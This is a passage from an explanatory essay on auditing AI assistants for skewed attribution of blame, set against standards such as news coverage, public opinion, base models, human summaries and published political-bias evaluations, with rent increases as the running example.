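| Newspaper articles | 45% | 15 points lower |
| The base model | 30% | the same |
| Last year's version of the assistant | 20% | 10 points higher |
| Answers written by housing economists | 15% | 15 points higher |

A tenants' group could quote the first row as evidence that the assistant is biased in favor of landlords, and a landlords' association could quote the last row as evidence that it is biased against them, without either group making an arithmetic error.

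### Newspapers and the public

News coverage is the easiest standard to apply because coders can use nearly the same codebook for articles and answers. If an assistant blames landlords less than newspapers do, people who switch from newspapers to the assistant will hear less about landlords. But the newspapers aren't necessarily right. Editors look for new events, so an investor who evicts forty families gets more articles than a zoning rule that has blocked new homes for fifty years. Newspapers also disagree with each other. *China Daily* and the *New York Times* stressed the responsibility of opposite groups of countries for climate change, so an assistant that matched one would differ from the other.

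When a model's explanations depart from public opinion, many users will read explanations they don't share. But the public can be wrong about causes, and whether a model looks skewed depends on which public the auditor picks. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers consistently found that Americans preferred to explain poverty by the ability and effort of the poor. A study published in 1996 found that structural explanations were more popular in southern California. An assistant that mostly gave structural explanations would look skewed compared with the earlier findings but not with the California ones.

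Surveys are more useful for deciding which views an answer should mention. If a third of the public holds landlords responsible for high rents, an answer meant to list the common explanations is incomplete without landlords, even if they are not actually responsible.

### When each cause accounts for everything

In many cases, there is no correct figure for how much of a problem each actor caused, even for economists who know everything about the causes. An auditor therefore can't always use expert evidence to check how an assistant divides responsibility for, say, a rent increase.

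Take again the small town where a new hospital recruits four hundred nurses, and suppose the council has also frozen all building. Rents rise by £200 a month. Without the hospital, the existing flats would have been enough. Without the freeze, developers would have built flats for the nurses. Rents therefore rise only if both things happen:

| | Building allowed | Building frozen |
|---|---|---|
| No hospital | £0 | £0 |
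| Hospital opens | £0 | £200 |

A natural way to calculate how much of the increase a cause accounts for is to ask how much of it would disappear without that cause:

share = (increase with all causes − increase without this cause) / increase with all causes

The hospital's share is (200 − 0) / 200, or 100 percent, and the freeze's share is also 100 percent. The two shares add up to 200 percent, so they don't determine how to divide the blame. An assistant could name the council, the hospital or both as a cause without contradicting any fact about the town. The same formula gives 0 percent to each of the two assassins whose bullets would each have killed the mayor, because the mayor would still have died if either one were removed.

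One way to split the £200 anyway is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Whichever of the hospital and the freeze comes second adds the full £200, so each averages £100. But suppose the freeze needed both a council vote and a minister's approval. Counting these separately gives three necessary causes with a third each, which raises government's share from half to two thirds although nothing in the town has changed. The method starts from a list of causes, and the evidence doesn't determine how finely to divide them.

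Correct shares do exist when effects add up. If the hospital alone would have raised rents by £50, the freeze alone by £150 and both together by £200, then they account for 25 and 75 percent of the increase, and an assistant that calls the hospital the main cause is mistaken. In many real problems, some effects add up and others don't. Tonnes of carbon dioxide add up, so researchers can calculate what share of emissions comes from cars. But petrol produces emissions only if a company sells it and a driver burns it, so no measurement can divide the cars' share between oil companies and drivers.

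Economists can still rule out causes that had no effect and estimate what each remedy would achieve. But whether the council deserves more blame than the hospital depends partly on what each owed the tenants, and economists have no special authority on that question. An auditor can usually get no more than a range from experts. If twenty housing economists attribute between 30 and 80 percent of the problem to councils, an assistant that gives a figure of 60 percent is within the range of expert opinion, while one that gives 95 percent is outside it.

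### Base models and earlier versions

If the prompts are equivalent, comparing an assistant with its base model, as Peter and colleagues did, can show what post-training changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. Suppose a base model blames immigrants for high rents in 20 percent of its answers, because many people on internet forums do, and the assistant does so in 2 percent. That large change may be a correction. If the two models match, as in the first table, both could be skewed in the same direction. Developers of the most popular assistants also tend to keep their base models private, so outsiders can generally make this comparison only with open models.

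Kröger and Barkett test whether a provider has changed its system instructions by comparing an assistant's answers with its earlier ones, which outsiders can always save. In an experiment with a real system prompt from Grok 4, the test classified all 50 comparisons correctly. However, it would miss any steering that was present from the day of release, and it would also flag a provider for removing a skew.

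### The same task done by people

A closer comparison is with people who were given the same task. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 language models' summaries of BBC News articles with one-sentence summaries written by people. One article was about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The human summary lists the animals and credits the study. A model's summary begins "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries fit the facts, but *Frame In, Frame Out* counts only the model's as framed, meaning that it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using evaluative wording or assigning responsibility.

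Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert also labelled 320 of the model-written summaries, and kappa between the expert's labels and the vote was 0.62. The expert found a frame in 77.8 percent of the summaries voted "framed" and in 16.3 percent of those voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages as weights to correct the framing rate. For example, if the vote marks 60 percent of a set as framed, the corrected rate is 0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163, or 53 percent.

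That is also about the rate they report for human summaries of political news. The human rate for health and science was 31 percent. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all of them did in political news. Small models often fell below the human rates, perhaps because some of their summaries were too poor to express any interpretation. All these models are now old, so the study's design is more useful than its ranking of models.

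The study's main advantage is that people and models summarised the same articles, so differences in the events can't explain differences in framing. The correction is less reliable, because the expert checked only the models' summaries but the researchers applied the resulting weights to people's summaries too. If 25 percent of the human summaries that the vote marked "not framed" did contain a frame, instead of 16.3 percent, the human rate for health and science would be about 38 percent rather than 31. The weights also depend on how common framing is in the texts the expert read, so using the same weights for every system brings their rates closer together and probably understates the real differences.

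The human standard also reflected one organisation's house style. Models with further training on these BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their counterparts without it. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the other models had never learned how the BBC writes summaries, and a tabloid's summaries of the same articles would have set a different standard. Length may also have played a small part, since framed summaries averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. Those figures are surprisingly high for a task that calls for one sentence, so either some systems wrote far more than the BBC's writers or the figures count something other than words.

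The label doesn't record who gets the blame, so a summary that faults a minister and one that faults a trade union both count as framed. To test attributions, an auditor could pay forty people to answer "Why are rents so high?" in 150 words for a general reader, give the assistant the same instructions, and have coders apply the statement codebook without knowing who wrote what. Any difference would be relative to those forty people, so the result would depend on whether they were economists or advisers at a tenants' charity.

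The spread among the writers matters as well as their average. If the councils' share of causal statements runs from 10 to 80 percent across the forty writers, an assistant at 60 percent falls within that range. But an assistant that stays near 60 percent gives everyone much the same explanation, instead of the variety they would get from reading different writers.

### How developers test for equal treatment

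Anthropic and OpenAI publish tests that check whether a model treats opposing political sides alike, which doesn't require anyone to know the correct shares of responsibility. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, made from nine kinds of task on 150 topics. The prompts in a pair ask for the same sort of help from opposing positions, such as essays for Democratic and for Republican health policies. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other would score badly. Separate scores record whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

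In the first published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 without system instructions, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. An Anthropic post of October 14 gives Opus 5.5 and two smaller models 99 percent, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run site.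 Scores this close to the maximum can no longer be used to distinguish these models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, but this makes the graders look more interchangeable than they are. Most pairs pass, so the two would often agree by chance. If each grader passed 90 percent of pairs, which is close to the average of the six scores above, chance agreement would be 82 percent and kappa about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to GPT-5 sometimes passing pairs in which one answer was helpful and neutral in tone but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

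OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, and lower scores are better. The kind closest to attribution, and one of the three most common, is "asymmetric coverage", which means stressing one perspective or omitting others when several legitimate ones exist and the user hasn't asked for one side. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made answers less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

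OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were about politics, almost a tenth of the political answers could show bias without contradicting the estimate.

### Would these tests notice skewed blame?

An assistant can get a perfect score on Anthropic's paired test and still distribute blame very unevenly. Suppose it passes by writing equally good essays blaming landlords and planning rules for high rents when users request them. When a user only asks why rents are high, the same assistant might name planning rules in 95 answers out of 100 and landlords in 10. The test would miss this because its prompts already specify what to blame, so the assistant never has to choose.

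The test can detect reluctance to blame one side. If the essay against landlords is thorough and the essay against planning rules is a few hedged bullet points, the pair fails. But the pairs leave out any view that belongs to neither side. The Gulf War coverage that Entman described could have passed by giving equal space to immediate war and to sanctions, even if it never mentioned negotiation.

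Equal treatment can also conflict with the evidence. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate, but its grader also checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence. When research clearly favours one side, an accurate model will have weaker evidence for the other and may score lower.

OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring blame, because it includes neutral questions and checks for missing perspectives. But someone has to decide which perspectives are legitimate. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its idea of objectivity and used them to refine and check the grader, so the test depends on a standard of correct coverage set by the company whose models it measures. The grader also scores each answer separately, so an assistant that mentions landlords in every answer but always puts councils first and gives them most of the statements might lose very little on any single answer.

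An auditor could adapt the paired design by keeping the facts the same and changing only who is in charge. Two prompts would describe a city where rents rose by 30 percent after the council rejected several large housing schemes, with Democrats running the council in one prompt and Republicans in the other. If the assistant blames the Republican council in 70 percent of answers and the Democratic one in 40 percent, it is applying a double standard. The auditor can conclude this without knowing how much blame either council deserves, but the test would not detect a problem with an assistant that excused both equally.

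### Errors, leanings and omissions

Suppose an assistant tells a user that foreign buyers are the main cause of high rents in a town where they own no homes. This conflicts with the evidence, so the auditor can report an error from that one answer, regardless of which political party would like it.

A skew among defensible views is harder to show. Suppose an assistant is asked 100 times about the town with the hospital and names only the council in 95 of its answers. All 95 answers may be accurate. The auditor can show that the assistant leans towards blaming the council only by comparing its answers with a standard, which the audit should name. Using two or three standards is better. If the assistant blamed councils more than newspapers did, and also more than the public and a panel of economists did, the finding would be hard to dismiss as the product of one odd comparison.

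People who disagree with each other should write the list of causes and remedies used to check for omissions, and finish it before anyone reads the answers. Establishing that a model omits something also takes many answers. If none of 100 independent answers to a question suggests taxing investors, the model could still suggest it about 3 percent of the time.

Some omissions are more serious than others. Rents in the town would not have risen without the building freeze, so a user whose answer never mentions it will misunderstand what happened. Leaving out a remedy that only a few specialists defend may do no harm, especially in a short answer.

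### Too cautious or too far left

Van der Ven and colleagues criticised chatbots for suggesting small steps rather than changes to the economic system. The criticism holds even if those changes are bad ideas, because people can't weigh an option they have never heard of, and an assistant that gives millions of users the same short list may narrow what they think is possible.

Other critics complain that models lean left. Kröger and Barkett cite a series of studies in which models tended to express left-leaning or liberal views on social issues. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that a US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government, though it wasn't clear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) says the new procurement rules and accusations of bias are putting pressure on OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Conservatives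 have a fair complaint if the assistants they rely on consistently favour the other side, even if each answer is defensible.

But a political lean in a model's stated opinions doesn't show that it assigns blame with the same lean. The studies that Kröger and Barkett cite often found libertarian attitudes on economic topics, which could lead a model to blame high rents on zoning. Naming governments most often also has no obvious political direction. People on the left are more likely to agree that "governments failed to cap rents", and people on the right that "governments failed to permit building". The auditor therefore has to record what the actor supposedly did wrong as well as which actor was named.

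Both groups of critics could be right about the same assistant. It might agree with Democrats more often than with Republicans and still never question economic growth, which neither party proposes to end. Critics who say it leans left are comparing it with the electorate, while those who say it is too cautious are comparing it with the full range of proposals.

One reply to the charge of caution is that assistants rarely name some remedies because the evidence for them is weak. A doctor who doesn't mention an untested drug isn't biased against it. Engineers know how wind farms affect emissions, but no country has deliberately stopped its economic growth to cut emissions, so an assistant that recommends wind farms may be giving good advice. Defenders of larger reforms can answer that requiring evidence would always favour the status quo, since a reform can't have a track record until somebody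 tries it. How much a track record matters depends on the question. Someone who asks for the best remedy mainly needs one that works, but someone who asks for the options should also hear about untested ones and be told that they are untested.

An auditor could check whether the strength of the evidence explains which remedies assistants omit. Experts who hadn't seen the assistants' answers would rate the evidence for fifty remedies, and the auditor would compare the ratings with how often assistants name each one. Peter and colleagues' results suggest that the two would match only loosely. After post-training, models were less likely to mention nuclear power, which has supplied low-carbon electricity for decades, and more likely to mention basic income, which governments have mostly tried in pilots. But nuclear plants are expensive and slow to build, so the experts should rate each remedy's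 cost and speed separately from whether it works.
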